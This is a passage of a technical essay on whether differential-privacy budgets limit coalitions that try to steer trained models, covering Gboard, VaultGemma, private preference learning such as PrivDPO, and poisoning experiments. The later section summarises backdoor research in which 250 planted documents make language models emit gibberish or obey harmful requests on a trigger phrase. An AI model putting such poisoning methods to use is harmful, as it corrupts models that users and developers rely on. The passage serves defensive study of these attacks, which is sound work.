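Google has used differential privacy for years in the models that predict the next word on its phone keyboard, Gboard. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that Google had launched more than 30 of these models by February 2024, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 at δ = 10^(−10). The privacy unit is everything on one device. Ted's list gives ε from 0.69 to 10.61 for Gboard models, but at δ = 10^(−5), so the two ranges aren't directly comparable.

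The phones train by federated learning. In each round, several thousand phones compute an update from their own data, the server adds the updates, and noise hides each phone's contribution. Phones take part only when they are idle, charging and on an unmetered network, so the server can't draw them at random as DP-SGD draws records. Google instead limits how often each phone takes part and uses noise that partly cancels from one round to the next.

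Since there is no random sampling, the formulas for Gaussian noise in the second section apply directly. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports ρ, the concentrated-privacy parameter, for models in four countries. With μ = √(2ρ), one phone in Brazil can shift an outcome by at most 0.17 standard deviations, so it takes six phones to shift it by one standard deviation. In Portugal, where the population of phones is twenty times smaller, a single phone can shift an outcome by 1.22 standard deviations, enough to raise a probability from 10% to 48%.

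These are worst cases. In Portugal, about 6,000 phones contribute to each round, and one phone takes part in at most six of the 320 rounds. A phone comes close to the limit only if it sends the largest permitted update every time, always in the same direction, and the outcome depends on a difference as small as those updates make. Getting the keyboard to suggest a brand of mattress would probably take far more than one phone, though the guarantee doesn't rule out that one would be enough.

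Using more phones per round helps a little. In Brazil, Google nearly doubled the number per round, from about 6,500 to 12,000, and increased the noise in proportion, which left the model about as accurate. The shift per phone would have fallen by almost half if each phone had still taken part only once. But the larger rounds used up the population faster and some phones took part twice, so the number of phones needed for a shift of one standard deviation rose only from about five to six.

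A better method of generating noise had a larger effect in Indonesia, where it reduced ρ from 0.94 to 0.20 with no loss of accuracy. This lowered the possible shift per phone from 1.37 to 0.63 standard deviations.

All of these limits assume that phones follow the instructions. In the algorithms from McMahan and colleagues and from *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), each phone clips its own update before sending it. Someone who modifies the software could skip the clipping and send an update a thousand times too large. A server that sees individual updates could clip them again. For some models, however, Google uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates, so it can't check the length of any one of them. Skipping the clipping doesn't weaken the privacy of honest users,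 but the group bound no longer applies to the coalition's phones.

### Coalition sizes compared

The table lists these cases from the largest dataset to the smallest. All VaultGemma figures assume 12.7 billion sequences. The Stack Overflow rows use two of the budgets that Charles and colleagues tested. Where the published settings allow a calculation, the last column gives the smallest number of units that could shift an outcome by one standard deviation. Such a shift can raise a probability from 10% to 39%.

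| Training run | Unit | ε | δ | Units | 1/ε | Black-box bound empty from | As a share of units | One standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, pretraining | 1,024 tokens | 2 | 1.1 × 10^(−10) | 12.7 billion | 0.5 | 13 | 1 in 1 billion | about 21 |
| Gboard, Brazil | device | 0.98 | 10^(−10) | 16.6 million | 1.0 | 25 | 1 in 660,000 | 6 |
| Gboard, Indonesia | device | 3.93 | 10^(−10) | 8.9 million | 0.25 | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million | 2 |
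| Gboard, Spain | device | 3.46 | 10^(−10) | 4.2 million | 0.29 | 8 | 1 in 530,000 | 2 |
| Gboard, Portugal | device | 8.19 | 10^(−10) | 830,000 | 0.12 | 4 | 1 in 210,000 | 1 |
| Stack Overflow, fine-tuning | user | 1 | 1.1 × 10^(−9) | 342,477 | 1.0 | 22 | 1 in 16,000 | – |
| Stack Overflow, fine-tuning | user | 4 | 1.1 × 10^(−9) | 342,477 | 0.25 | 7 | 1 in 49,000 | – |

The last column can be smaller than the black-box column because the two measure different things. In Brazil, the black-box bound still limits the influence of 24 phones, but only on outcomes that were almost impossible on honest data. For an outcome with a 10% probability, the bound is already weak at two phones, where it allows a rise to 71%, compared with 17% under the Gaussian formula.

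Every value of 1/ε in the table is one or less. Pai and Roth's guarantee against collusion requires a coalition much smaller than 1/ε, so it doesn't cover even one unit in any of these runs. By the usual standards of private machine learning, ε = 10 is reasonable, as Xu and Zhang note, and ε = 1 is strong, but those standards concern what an attacker can learn about one person. For a coalition of ten, ε = 1 gives a group loss of 10, which is too large to limit any outcome of ordinary probability in practice.

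In all seven rows, the black-box bound becomes vacuous at close to 1 + ln(1/δ)/ε units, consistent with the rule from the second section. Dataset size affects this number only through the choice of δ, so as datasets grow, the same few units go from a noticeable share of the data to a negligible one.

A company with more data can choose a smaller ε, as Google has done in Brazil. Brazil has twenty times as many phones as Portugal, and a coalition there needs about seven times as many phones to reach one standard deviation. The number of phones that the guarantee constrains therefore grows more slowly than the population, though the two runs also differ in length.

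Some deployments can't be placed in the table because information is missing. Microsoft's suggested replies in Office use ε = 4 and a δ below 10^(−7), so the black-box bound would end at about six units. Ted could not find a stated privacy unit for this product, though another Microsoft post suggests the company's privacy budget for machine learning covers each user's data over six months. If so, a user who contributes for two years would count as four units. OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* describes a public register with a standard card for each deployment, which should make such comparisons easier.

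### Influence through the pretraining data

A budget for fine-tuning limits only what a coalition does with the fine-tuning data. The guarantee compares two runs that start from the same pretrained model. If a coalition has already changed that model by publishing web pages, both runs start from the changed model, so the guarantee does not limit the effect of those pages. Sinha and colleagues warn about the equivalent problem for privacy. A company may describe its model as private when the guarantee covers only the last stage of training, and the model may have memorised personal information before that.

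Google, for example, first trains its keyboard models without privacy protection on C4, a public collection of web text, and then continues training them on phones with privacy protection. The limit for one standard deviation may be six phones in Brazil, but web pages have no corresponding limit.

The same text can also reach a model through both pretraining and fine-tuning. To measure what private fine-tuning adds, Charles and colleagues removed near-duplicates of the fine-tuning data from C4 before pretraining, as well as every page from stackoverflow.com. A company that fine-tunes an existing model on Stack Overflow posts would normally not do this. A coalition of users could then influence the model both through their posts in the fine-tuning data and through copies of those posts in the pretraining data, where the limit on each user's influence during fine-tuning doesn't apply.

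A privacy guarantee from pretraining still holds after fine-tuning if the fine-tuning doesn't use the protected data again. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* calls this property post-processing invariance. If a company fine-tunes VaultGemma on its own customer emails without differential privacy, the limit on the influence of 21 web sequences still holds for the finished model, as long as the emails don't depend on those sequences. The influence of the customers who wrote the emails has no such limit.

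## Which coalition sizes do budgets in preference learning constrain?

The mattress voters only choose between answers and write no text for the chatbot to imitate, so they influence it through preference learning, which usually follows fine-tuning. When researchers protect whole preference records, their guarantees become vacuous once a coalition controls somewhere between two and 23 records. Methods that protect only the choice have budgets that look equally weak, but they also add noise to every honest choice. In a simple vote count, that noise could hide a coalition of several hundred people.

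### From choices to a trained model

A preference record consists of a prompt, two answers and a label that marks the better answer. RLHF usually starts by turning such records into a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The scores are meant to fit the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer answer a to answer b with probability

$$s(r_a-r_b),\qquad s(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

An answer that scores one point more than its rival should therefore win 73% of the time. The company then tunes the chatbot to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

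Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and tunes the chatbot on the labels directly. For a prompt x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, its loss is

$$-\ln s\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}\right),$$

where π is the chatbot in training, π₀ is the starting model and β is a constant. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the preferred answer by a larger factor than that of the rejected one.

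### What to protect, and at which stage

A company has to decide which part of a record to protect. Much of the existing work covers the label alone, as Cho and Sun (2026) note in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*. Protecting only the label suits paid annotators, who judge prompts and answers the company gives them. Users who rate their own conversations also write the prompts, which may describe an illness or a legal problem, so Cho and Sun protect the whole record.

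The same decision determines which coalitions the guarantee covers. A guarantee for labels covers people who vote dishonestly on a fixed set of questions, but not users who write hundreds of prompts about beds and then vote on the answers, because those users change more than labels.

The company also has to decide where to add noise. It can do so at every stage of RLHF or only while training the reward model. It can also generate artificial preference records with a private procedure and train on those, as in *DPPrefSyn*, the method from *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026). Any number of models can then learn from the artificial records without using more of the privacy budget, whereas each new private training run on the real labels would use more.

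### Budgets for whole records

Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023), in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, applied differential privacy to every stage of RLHF. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models to summarise Reddit posts, using reference summaries for 100,000 posts, then trained a reward model on 179,000 comparisons, and finally used reinforcement learning on another 200,000 posts to raise the summariser's reward scores. Each stage used DP-SGD with the same ε. Because the stages used separate data, that ε covers the whole process for anyone who contributes only one record. A person with one record in every stage counts as a coalition of three.

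The reward model needs its own privacy guarantee even though the last stage also adds noise. Otherwise, every training step in the last stage would depend on all 179,000 comparisons through the reward model's scores, and the usual privacy calculation for randomly sampled batches would no longer apply.

For the largest model, imitation alone gave an average score of about 0.5. The full private process gave 0.40 at ε = 1, 1.14 at ε = 2 and 0.93 at ε = 8, compared with 1.49 without privacy. At ε = 1, all three model sizes scored lower after the full process than after imitation alone, so the harm from the noise outweighed the benefit of learning from preferences. Wu and colleagues think better tuning and larger models would narrow the gap.

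Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, replaced the optimiser with their DP-AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter, as most language-model training does. They used DPO to tune an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and scored its answers with a public reward model. The score was 1.49 at ε = 1, 1.70 at ε = 2 and 1.88 at ε = 3, the last being about the same as without privacy. They recommend an ε between 2 and 5.

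Chen and colleagues' results need some caution. The model scored 1.60 at ε = 0, where it can learn nothing from the data, so training at ε = 1 again made it worse. They also describe their privacy calculation in two ways. In one place they add up the budget over three passes through the data, and in another they use a privacy accountant for randomly sampled batches, although they explain elsewhere that their batches don't meet its conditions. So it is unclear how much noise the model tolerated at ε = 3.

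Cho and Sun add noise only to the reward model, a linear scoring rule trained on a public chatbot's internal representation of each answer. The chatbot has two billion parameters, which stay fixed. To answer a prompt, the system draws N answers from the chatbot and returns the one with the highest score. This step uses the preference records only through the private scoring rule, so it causes no further privacy loss.

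A scoring rule is easier to train privately than a chatbot. Its gradient for one record has a known maximum length, so developers can set a clipping limit that rarely shortens it. A chatbot's gradient depends on the gradient of an answer's log-probability, which can be arbitrarily large when the answer is unlikely. Clipping then shortens many gradients and distorts what the model learns.

With 32,000 training comparisons, the scoring rule agreed with human choices on 58.9% of held-out comparisons at ε = 0.5 and 59.7% at ε = 2. Private DPO reached about 52% and a private version of full RLHF about 53%. These two figures aren't fully comparable with the scoring rule's, because Cho and Sun judged those methods by which answer the tuned chatbot assigned a higher probability. But lowering ε from 2 to 0.5 reduced the scoring rule's agreement by less than one percentage point, and the guarantee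 at the smaller budget covers about three times as many records before it becomes vacuous.

Drawing answers from a fixed chatbot also limits coalitions, whatever the value of ε. Suppose the public chatbot recommends a certain mattress in 0.1% of its answers about beds. With N = 32, at least one draw contains the recommendation only 3.1% of the time, so even a coalition with complete control of the scoring rule can't get it recommended more often. If the chatbot already recommends the mattress in 5% of its answers, the limit rises to 81%, so this protects only against answers that the public chatbot rarely gives. The limit disappears if the company then tunes the chatbot on the scores.

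Cho and Sun's theory also suggests how large a coalition such a system could afford to constrain. For a linear scoring rule with d features and n comparisons, they prove that the loss in quality is at most on the order of

$$\frac{d}{n}+\frac{d}{n^2\varepsilon^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The first term is the ordinary error from limited data, and the second is the cost of privacy. To keep the group loss of k records at 1, the company needs ε = 1/k, which turns the second term into dk²/n². That is smaller than d/n as long as k is below √n, or about 180 for 32,000 comparisons. The formula leaves out constants that could change this number considerably, so it is only a rough guide.

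### DP-SGD on 161,000 comparisons

Whole-record privacy has worked much less well for DPO on larger models. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, used DP-SGD to train a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on 161,000 comparisons from Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of human judgements about how helpful and harmless a chatbot's answers are. Their privacy budget was ε = 16, far larger than in the other papers. Reward accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons where training had favoured the answer that people preferred, was 55%, compared with 64% without privacy and 50% for guessing. Changing the clipping limit over a thousandfold range brought no clear improvement.

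At ε = 16, one record can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e^16, or nearly nine million. An outcome with a 10% probability on honest data could become practically certain, so the bound doesn't limit even a coalition of one.

The formula for Gaussian noise gives only slightly more protection. Training used each record once, with a noise multiplier of 0.37, so one added record can shift an outcome by 1/0.37, or 2.7, standard deviations. That could raise a 10% probability to 92%. Neither calculation accounts for the random order of the records, so both probably overstate one record's influence.

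Such a small amount of noise per record could spoil the training because DP-SGD adds noise to each of the three billion parameters. Along any one direction, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.37 times the clipping limit, but the whole noise vector is about 20,000 times as long as that limit. The 64 clipped gradients in a batch can add up to at most 64 times the limit. The noise is therefore far larger than the summed gradients, but it barely hinders a coalition whose gradients all point in one direction.

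The table gives black-box bounds for these runs. Wu and colleagues set δ to one divided by the dataset size, and the table uses the 179,000 comparisons as that size.

| Training run | ε | δ | One record can raise a 10% probability to | Bound vacuous from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, strictest budget | 1 | 5.6 × 10^(−6) | 27% | 13 records |
| Wu and colleagues, loosest budget | 8 | 5.6 × 10^(−6) | over 99.9% | 3 |
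| Chen and colleagues, lowest recommended | 2 | 10^(−5) | 74% | 7 |
| Chen and colleagues, highest recommended | 5 | 10^(−5) | 99% | 4 |
| Cho and Sun, strictest budget | 0.5 | 10^(−5) | 16% | 23 |
| Cho and Sun, loosest budget | 2 | 10^(−5) | 74% | 7 |
| Jiang and colleagues, DP-SGD | 16 | 6.2 × 10^(−7) | over 99.9% | 2 |

### PrivDPO

Jiang and colleagues argue that DP-SGD hides far more than it needs to when the prompts and answers are public. Their own method, PrivDPO, protects only the label. It relies on a simple property of the DPO gradient. For each comparison, let v be the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. A training step on that comparison pushes the model along v by an amount proportional to

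$$\psi=s\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)}\right).$$

At the start of training, ψ is ½, and it approaches 0 as the model learns to predict the label. If the annotator had chosen the other answer, v would have been multiplied by ψ − 1 instead of ψ. The label changes only this multiplier, by exactly 1, and v depends only on the text, so noise along v is enough to hide the label.

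PrivDPO handles each comparison as follows.

1. It computes ψ, which ordinary DPO does anyway.
2. With probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), it replaces ψ with ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1). Otherwise it replaces ψ with ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1).
3. It multiplies the comparison's loss by the new value divided by ψ, which changes the gradient in the same proportion. The software therefore never has to handle each record's gradient separately.
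4. It averages the gradients in a batch of 64 comparisons and updates the model. Training uses every comparison once.

For example, when ε = 1 and ψ = ½, the push is +1.08 with probability 73% and −1.08 with probability 27%, which averages to +0.5, as in ordinary DPO. Reversing the label swaps these probabilities. Either push is therefore at most e times as likely under one label as under the other, which is the condition for ε = 1 with δ = 0.

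DPO usually follows a round of fine-tuning on the preferred answers, which would reveal the labels. Jiang and colleagues instead fine-tune on both answers equally, so this round doesn't use the labels.

The table compares the reward accuracy of PrivDPO on Anthropic-HH with that of randomised response, which flips each label with a fixed probability and then runs ordinary DPO.

| Method | Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | Qwen, 3 billion | Llama, 3 billion |
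|---|---|---|---|
| DPO without privacy | 62.5% | 64.8% | 66.2% |
| PrivDPO, ε = 1 | 59.8% | 63.6% | 64.9% |
| Randomised response, ε = 1 | 58.8% | 60.3% | 62.7% |
| PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 | 56.9% | 59.4% | 61.1% |
| Randomised response, ε = 0.5 | 54.6% | 58.6% | 59.0% |

At ε = 1, PrivDPO came within three percentage points of ordinary DPO for every model. Most of these figures come from a single training run, and Jiang and colleagues report that accuracy varied by about one point between runs, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. PrivDPO's advantage over randomised response was clearer for larger models. At ε = 0.5, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached 65.2% with PrivDPO and 55.5% with randomised response. When GPT-4.1 compared answers from the three small models at ε = 0.5, it chose PrivDPO's over ordinary DPO's 40% to 49% of the time.

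### What happens to a coalition's push?

PrivDPO is unbiased, so the average push from each comparison is the same as without privacy. This helps accuracy but also preserves a coalition's average influence. Reversing a label changes that comparison's average push by exactly 1 along v, just as in ordinary DPO. If k members reverse labels on comparisons with similar directions, the changes add up to k. PrivDPO also doesn't clip gradients, so a comparison with an unusually long v keeps its full effect.

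The only obstacle to the coalition is the noise around this average. For each comparison, its variance is

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{(e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2},$$

which gives a standard deviation of 0.96 at ε = 1 and 1.98 at ε = 0.5. One reversed label at ε = 1 therefore changes the push by about as much as the noise does. With ten labels that point the same way, the change is 10 and their combined noise is only about 3, because independent noise partly cancels.

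Randomised response weakens the coalition's reversed labels and other people's honest labels equally, so the coalition's share of the training signal stays the same. At ε = 1, it flips 27% of labels, which reduces the average effect of a label to 46% of its normal size.

For PrivDPO at ε = 1, the group theorem guarantees only weak protection against a coalition that controls more than one or two labels. But the theorem has to hold for every method with the same ε, including one that publishes each randomised label separately. Training mixes the labels together, which can protect much better than publishing them separately.

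### One question to 161,000 people

A simple vote shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a company asks 161,000 people one yes-or-no question, as many people as there are comparisons in Anthropic-HH. It applies randomised response at ε = 1, so it records the true answer with probability p = 73.1% and the opposite answer with probability q = 26.9%. If Y of the n recorded answers are yes, the company estimates the true number of yes votes as

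$$\frac{Y-nq}{p-q}.$$

This corrected count is right on average. Its noise comes from all n people, and each contributes the same variance as a comparison in PrivDPO. The standard deviation is therefore

$$\sqrt{161{,}000}\times 0.96\approx 385\text{ votes}.$$

If k people switch from no to yes, the corrected count rises by k on average. For k well below 385, this change is hard to distinguish from the noise. Suppose an outcome depends only on the corrected count and has a 10% probability on honest data. The table shows how far a coalition could raise that probability.

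| People who switch | Group theorem | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 10% |
| 2 | 74% | 10% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 10.5% |
| 100 | no practical limit | 15% |
| 385 | no practical limit | 39% |
| 500 | no practical limit | 51% |
| 1,610 | no practical limit | 99.8% |

Someone who saw every recorded answer could look only at those of ten suspected coalition members, where the noise is about 3 votes. The corrected count combines those ten noisy answers with 160,990 others and discards who gave which. In the terms of the second section, each answer alone has ε = 1, but the count behaves like a release with Gaussian noise and μ = 1/385, or 0.0026, per person.

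The protection comes entirely from the extra noise. If the company instead counted the true votes and added Laplace noise once, ε = 1 would require noise of only about 1.4 votes. The count would be far more accurate, but the protection against small groups would be much weaker, and a coalition of two or three could have a noticeable effect. The extra noise also makes a small coalition hard to find. Comparing the result with last month's would not show the company whether 100 people had colluded.

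### Do model weights behave like a count?

Jiang and colleagues stress that a trained model reveals much more than a count. Every answer in the vote moves the same number, whereas each comparison in DPO has its own direction v, so noise from a question about tax law may do little to hide a push towards a brand of mattress. Suppose only 1,000 of the 161,000 comparisons affect the model in the direction that matters to the coalition. At ε = 1, the noise in that direction is then about 30 labels, so reversing 30 labels could shift the model by one standard deviation. A coalition that can choose which comparisons to judge would choose ones like these.

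The directions overlap somewhat. Jiang and colleagues examined 32 gradients from the Qwen model and found that 20 directions accounted for 89% of their variation. If the gradients had been equally long and unrelated, 20 directions would have accounted for 63%. So different comparisons share some noise, but 32 gradients are too few to show how much 161,000 would share.

A simple attack also suggests that ordinary training keeps traces of individual labels. Given a prompt and its two answers, the attacker uses the model's probabilities to guess which answer the annotator preferred. Ordinary DPO on Anthropic-HH improved these guesses by 9.8 percentage points more for comparisons in the training data than for new ones. A model that stored only totals would show almost no such difference. With PrivDPO, the difference fell to 0.6 points at ε = 1 and to almost nothing at ε = 0.5. These results are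 consistent with noise that hides single labels well, though a more elaborate attack might find more, and the test didn't include coordinated labels.

The effects of training updates also don't simply add up, because each update changes the model from which later gradients are computed. A small early change might therefore grow or fade. For PrivDPO on a real model, the only proven limit is the group bound of kε, and the figure of 385 is at most a hint that small coalitions have less influence than this bound allows.

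### Participants who skip the noise

Annotators can't bypass the noise in PrivDPO because the company adds it. If the 161,000 voters' own devices added the noise instead, each person who tampered with theirs to send yes in place of an honest no would raise the corrected count by 1.58 votes at ε = 1, compared with 1 for an ordinary lie. The correction scales up every recorded answer to make up for the flipping, including tampered answers that were never flipped.

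*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2021) proves that this weakness is unavoidable when each person sends a single randomised message. If m out of n participants lie but follow the procedure, they can move an estimated proportion by about m/n, or by about m/(εn) if they bypass the noise. Tampering is therefore more powerful when ε is smaller. At ε = 0.1, one participant who bypasses the noise can move the estimate about as far as ten who lie but follow the procedure.

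### Constraining 1% of the labels

One percent of the comparisons in Anthropic-HH is 1,610 labels. Keeping the privacy loss for a group of that size at 1 requires a per-label ε of 1/1,610, or about 0.0006. Even then, a coalition of that size could raise the probability of an outcome from 10% to as much as 27%.

The smallest budget that Jiang and colleagues tested was ε = 0.5, roughly 800 times as large as ε = 0.0006. At the smaller budget, PrivDPO would replace each ψ, a number between 0 and 1, with a value near +1,610 or −1,610. Averaging over a batch of 64 would still leave noise about 200 times as large as the strongest possible signal. If the constants omitted from Cho and Sun's formula were equal, the privacy term for a linear scoring rule would be about 16 times the ordinary statistical error.

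In the yes-or-no vote, randomised response at this ε would record the true answer only 50.02% of the time, and the noise in the corrected count would be about 646,000 votes, four times the number of voters. If devices added the noise, 100 people who tampered with theirs could move the count by as much as 161,000 votes. A company that counted the true answers itself could get the same ε by adding Laplace noise of about 2,300 votes, an error of 1.4%. A trusted company can therefore constrain 1% of voters in a single count and keep the error small.

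A company that accepted a weaker guarantee than the group theorem's could also do much better with randomised response. It would need an ε of only about 0.25 to make the noise in the corrected count equal to 1,610 votes, and each device or server would then record the true answer 56% of the time. But this works only if the company publishes nothing except the count, and no one has proved anything similar for a chatbot's weights.

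One person might control that many labels. If 100 paid annotators divided the 161,000 comparisons equally, each would judge 1,610 of them. A dishonest annotator wouldn't need to recruit anyone else, and the group privacy loss for their labels would be 1,610 at ε = 1 per label.

Treating each annotator as the privacy unit, as per-user clipping does in fine-tuning, would limit this influence directly. Jiang and colleagues leave that extension of PrivDPO to future work. It would be hard with only 100 annotators, because noise that hides any one of them has to hide 1% of everything the model could learn. A company could instead spread the work over many more people and cap the number of labels from each. No single annotator would then control 1% of the data, though 1,610 annotators who agreed in advance how to vote still could.

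## What happens when coalitions try to steer privately trained models?

In experiments, differential privacy makes steering harder even for coalitions far too large for the group theorem to constrain. No theorem guarantees this extra protection, and it often comes with a large loss of accuracy.

The group theorem gives a minimum size below which no coalition can reach its goal, however it chooses its records. A successful attack in an experiment shows that a coalition of a certain size is enough, though a smaller one might succeed with better-chosen records. A failed attack shows only that one strategy didn't work, so if the 500 mattress voters fail with one pattern of votes, they might still succeed with another.

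### Coalitions that succeed without privacy

Very small coalitions can steer models that companies train in the ordinary way. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted documents in the training data to make the models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. At every model size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not.

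The largest models in this experiment trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but were no harder to steer. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the training data. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the planted examples made a model comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. In a related pretraining experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the planted behaviour.

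At the privacy budgets companies use, the group theorem gives a meaningful bound only for groups far smaller than 250 documents. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them would fill about 410 sequences of the length Google used for VaultGemma. VaultGemma's black-box bound is vacuous for 13 or more sequences. The Gaussian estimate in the fifth section implies that 410 sequences could shift an outcome by about 19 standard deviations, and that even the 100 documents that failed against ordinary training could shift it by almost eight. The guarantee doesn't rule out such an attack on VaultGemma. Souly and colleagues trained without differential privacy, so their results don't show whether clipping and noise would have prevented it.

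Small coalitions have also steered other kinds of models. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023) describes more than 2,000 training runs of a language model that assigns skills to freelancers based on their CVs. A tiny fraction of the freelancers, acting together, could exert significant control over the results. In preference learning, Hillel and colleagues steered a model with only a few hundred votes from one user, as the first section mentioned.

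### Planting a signal under DP-SGD

Solanki and colleagues tested how DP-SGD changes the size of the coalition needed to steer a model. In their experiments, a coalition controls some share of the training records, adds the same faint signal to each, and gives them all the same label. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, for example, the signal can be a small patch of altered pixels and the label can be 8. After training, the researchers add the signal to all the test images and count how often the model classifies them as 8. The critical mass is the smallest share of the training data that the coalition needs to control for this to happen nearly 100% of the time.

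They used four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10's small colour photographs, a collection of CVs labelled with skills, and a bank's records of which customers accepted a savings product. They varied ε from 1 to 15 with δ = 10^(−5), trained each configuration with three random seeds, and compared the results with ordinary training.

The critical mass rose as ε fell. The trend held when the coalition planted a grid of altered pixels instead of a patch, and when training rescaled every gradient to nearly the same length instead of clipping only the long ones.

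*Algorithmic Collective Action Directed at Fair and Private Learning Algorithms*, a poster by Solanki, Bhange and colleagues on early MNIST experiments, put the critical mass without privacy at around 0.1% of the training data, or 50 to 60 images. With DP-SGD the coalition needed more, but the group theorem rules out nothing at these sizes. At ε = 1 and δ = 10^(−5), the theorem is vacuous from 13 images upward, and 50 images have a group privacy loss of 50. The Gaussian formula doesn't give a useful limit either. If the privacy loss followed a bell curve, this budget would correspond to a shift of about 0.27 standard deviations per image, and 50 images could shift an outcome by about 13 standard deviations.

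For MNIST at ε = 1, the theorem and the experiments therefore leave a wide range for the number of images a coalition needs. If honest data would never produce a model that obeys the signal, then by the theorem a coalition needs at least 12 images to make such a model as likely as not. In the experiments, one simple strategy needs more than 50. A better strategy might succeed with some number in between.

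The table shows the models' accuracy without a coalition and the number of records at which the group theorem becomes vacuous. The accuracies are for a clipping limit equal to the median gradient length early in ordinary training.

| ε | Theorem vacuous from | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | CVs | Bank customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | – | 86% | 100% | 96% | 82% |
| 15 | 2 records | 61% | 97% | 86% | 82% |
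| 5 | 4 | 57% | 97% | 86% | 82% |
| 2.5 | 6 | 49% | 96% | 86% | 83% |
| 1.5 | 9 | 47% | 95% | 86% | 82% |
| 1.25 | 10 | 46% | 95% | 86% | 81% |
| 1 | 13 | 44% | 95% | 86% | 80% |

The effect of privacy on accuracy varied widely. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 25 percentage points at the loosest privacy budget and by 42 at the strictest. A lower clipping limit reduced these losses to 13 and 29 points. On the bank data, privacy made little difference to accuracy, and some private models were slightly more accurate than the ordinary one. Solanki and colleagues suggest that the noise may have prevented overfitting. They conclude that a company can't rely on privacy to keep out a coalition's influence without making its own model uncompetitive. The bank results fit this conclusion less well than the CIFAR-10 results, since privacy raised the critical mass on the bank data with almost no loss of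 accuracy.

### A bound in the other direction

Solanki and colleagues also prove a theorem about coalitions under DP-SGD, but it limits how badly a coalition can do, and a company needs a limit on how well it can do. The coalition wants to bring the model's parameters θ close to a target θ*. After T steps, with probability at least 1 − q, the remaining distance satisfies

$$\|\theta_T-\theta^*\|\le(1-\eta b)^T\,\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|+\frac{\sigma C}{m}\cdot\frac{1-(1-\eta b)^T}{b}\left(\sqrt d+\sqrt{2\ln(1/q)}\right).$$

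Here η is the step size, m the smallest batch size, d the number of parameters, C the clipping limit and σ the noise multiplier. The number b measures how strongly the coalition pulls the model towards its target and grows with the coalition's share of the data.

The first term describes the coalition's pull. Each step closes at least a fraction ηb of the remaining distance, so this term shrinks towards zero. The second term describes the noise, which keeps pushing the model away. After many steps, only the noise term matters, and it is proportional to σC/(mb). Doubling σ therefore doubles the distance within which the coalition is sure to end up, and a stronger pull reduces that distance.

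A company can't use this as a defence, because doubling the noise weakens the coalition's guarantee but may still let the coalition get as close to its target as before. The theorem also assumes that the coalition sees the model at every step and can choose new records in response. In Solanki and colleagues' experiments, the coalition planted the same signal throughout, so the theorem doesn't predict the critical masses they measured.

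### Early attacks on simple private models

In 2019, Ma and colleagues designed what they believed were the first poisoning attacks aimed at private learners. They attacked logistic regression and ridge regression, which have few parameters. The learners used one of two older methods instead of DP-SGD, adding noise either to the function that training minimises or to the finished model.

The attacks worked better when the attacker could alter more records. In one test with 317 artificial records and ε = 0.1, the attacker tried to bring the trained model close to a particular target. Half the squared distance between the model and the target averaged 3.43 when the attacker altered ten records and 1.20 when the attacker altered all 317.

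Ma and colleagues also attacked models trained on real data. One model used six measurements to predict whether a patient's spine was abnormal. By altering up to 100 of the 310 patients' records, the attacker made the model lean towards classifying a cluster of ten abnormal patients as normal, although ε was only 0.1. Another model, trained with ε = 1, rated red wines. Altering the records of 100 of the 1,598 wines, or 6.3%, moved the model's rating of a poor wine substantially towards a high one.

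All these attacks fell short of what the theorem permits. When the attacker alters all 317 points at ε = 0.1, the group loss is 31.7, so the theorem allows the average cost to fall by a factor of more than ten trillion. Ma and colleagues suggest that the gap may exist because the theorem uses only the privacy guarantee and does not account for how the learner works, or because their attacks were not strong enough.

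For learners that add noise to the finished model, the first explanation must be at least partly right. Let θ be the model before the noise, b the noise, which averages zero, and θ′ the attacker's target. Then the average cost is

$$\mathbb E\left[\tfrac12\|\theta+b-\theta'\|^2\right]=\tfrac12\|\theta-\theta'\|^2+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\,\|b\|^2.$$

The attacker can reduce only the first term. The second depends only on the noise, so the average cost can't fall below it however many records the attacker alters. The theorem's limit, by contrast, falls towards zero as k grows. The minimum set by the noise does little to help the company, because the same noise also moves its model away from the one that honest data would support.

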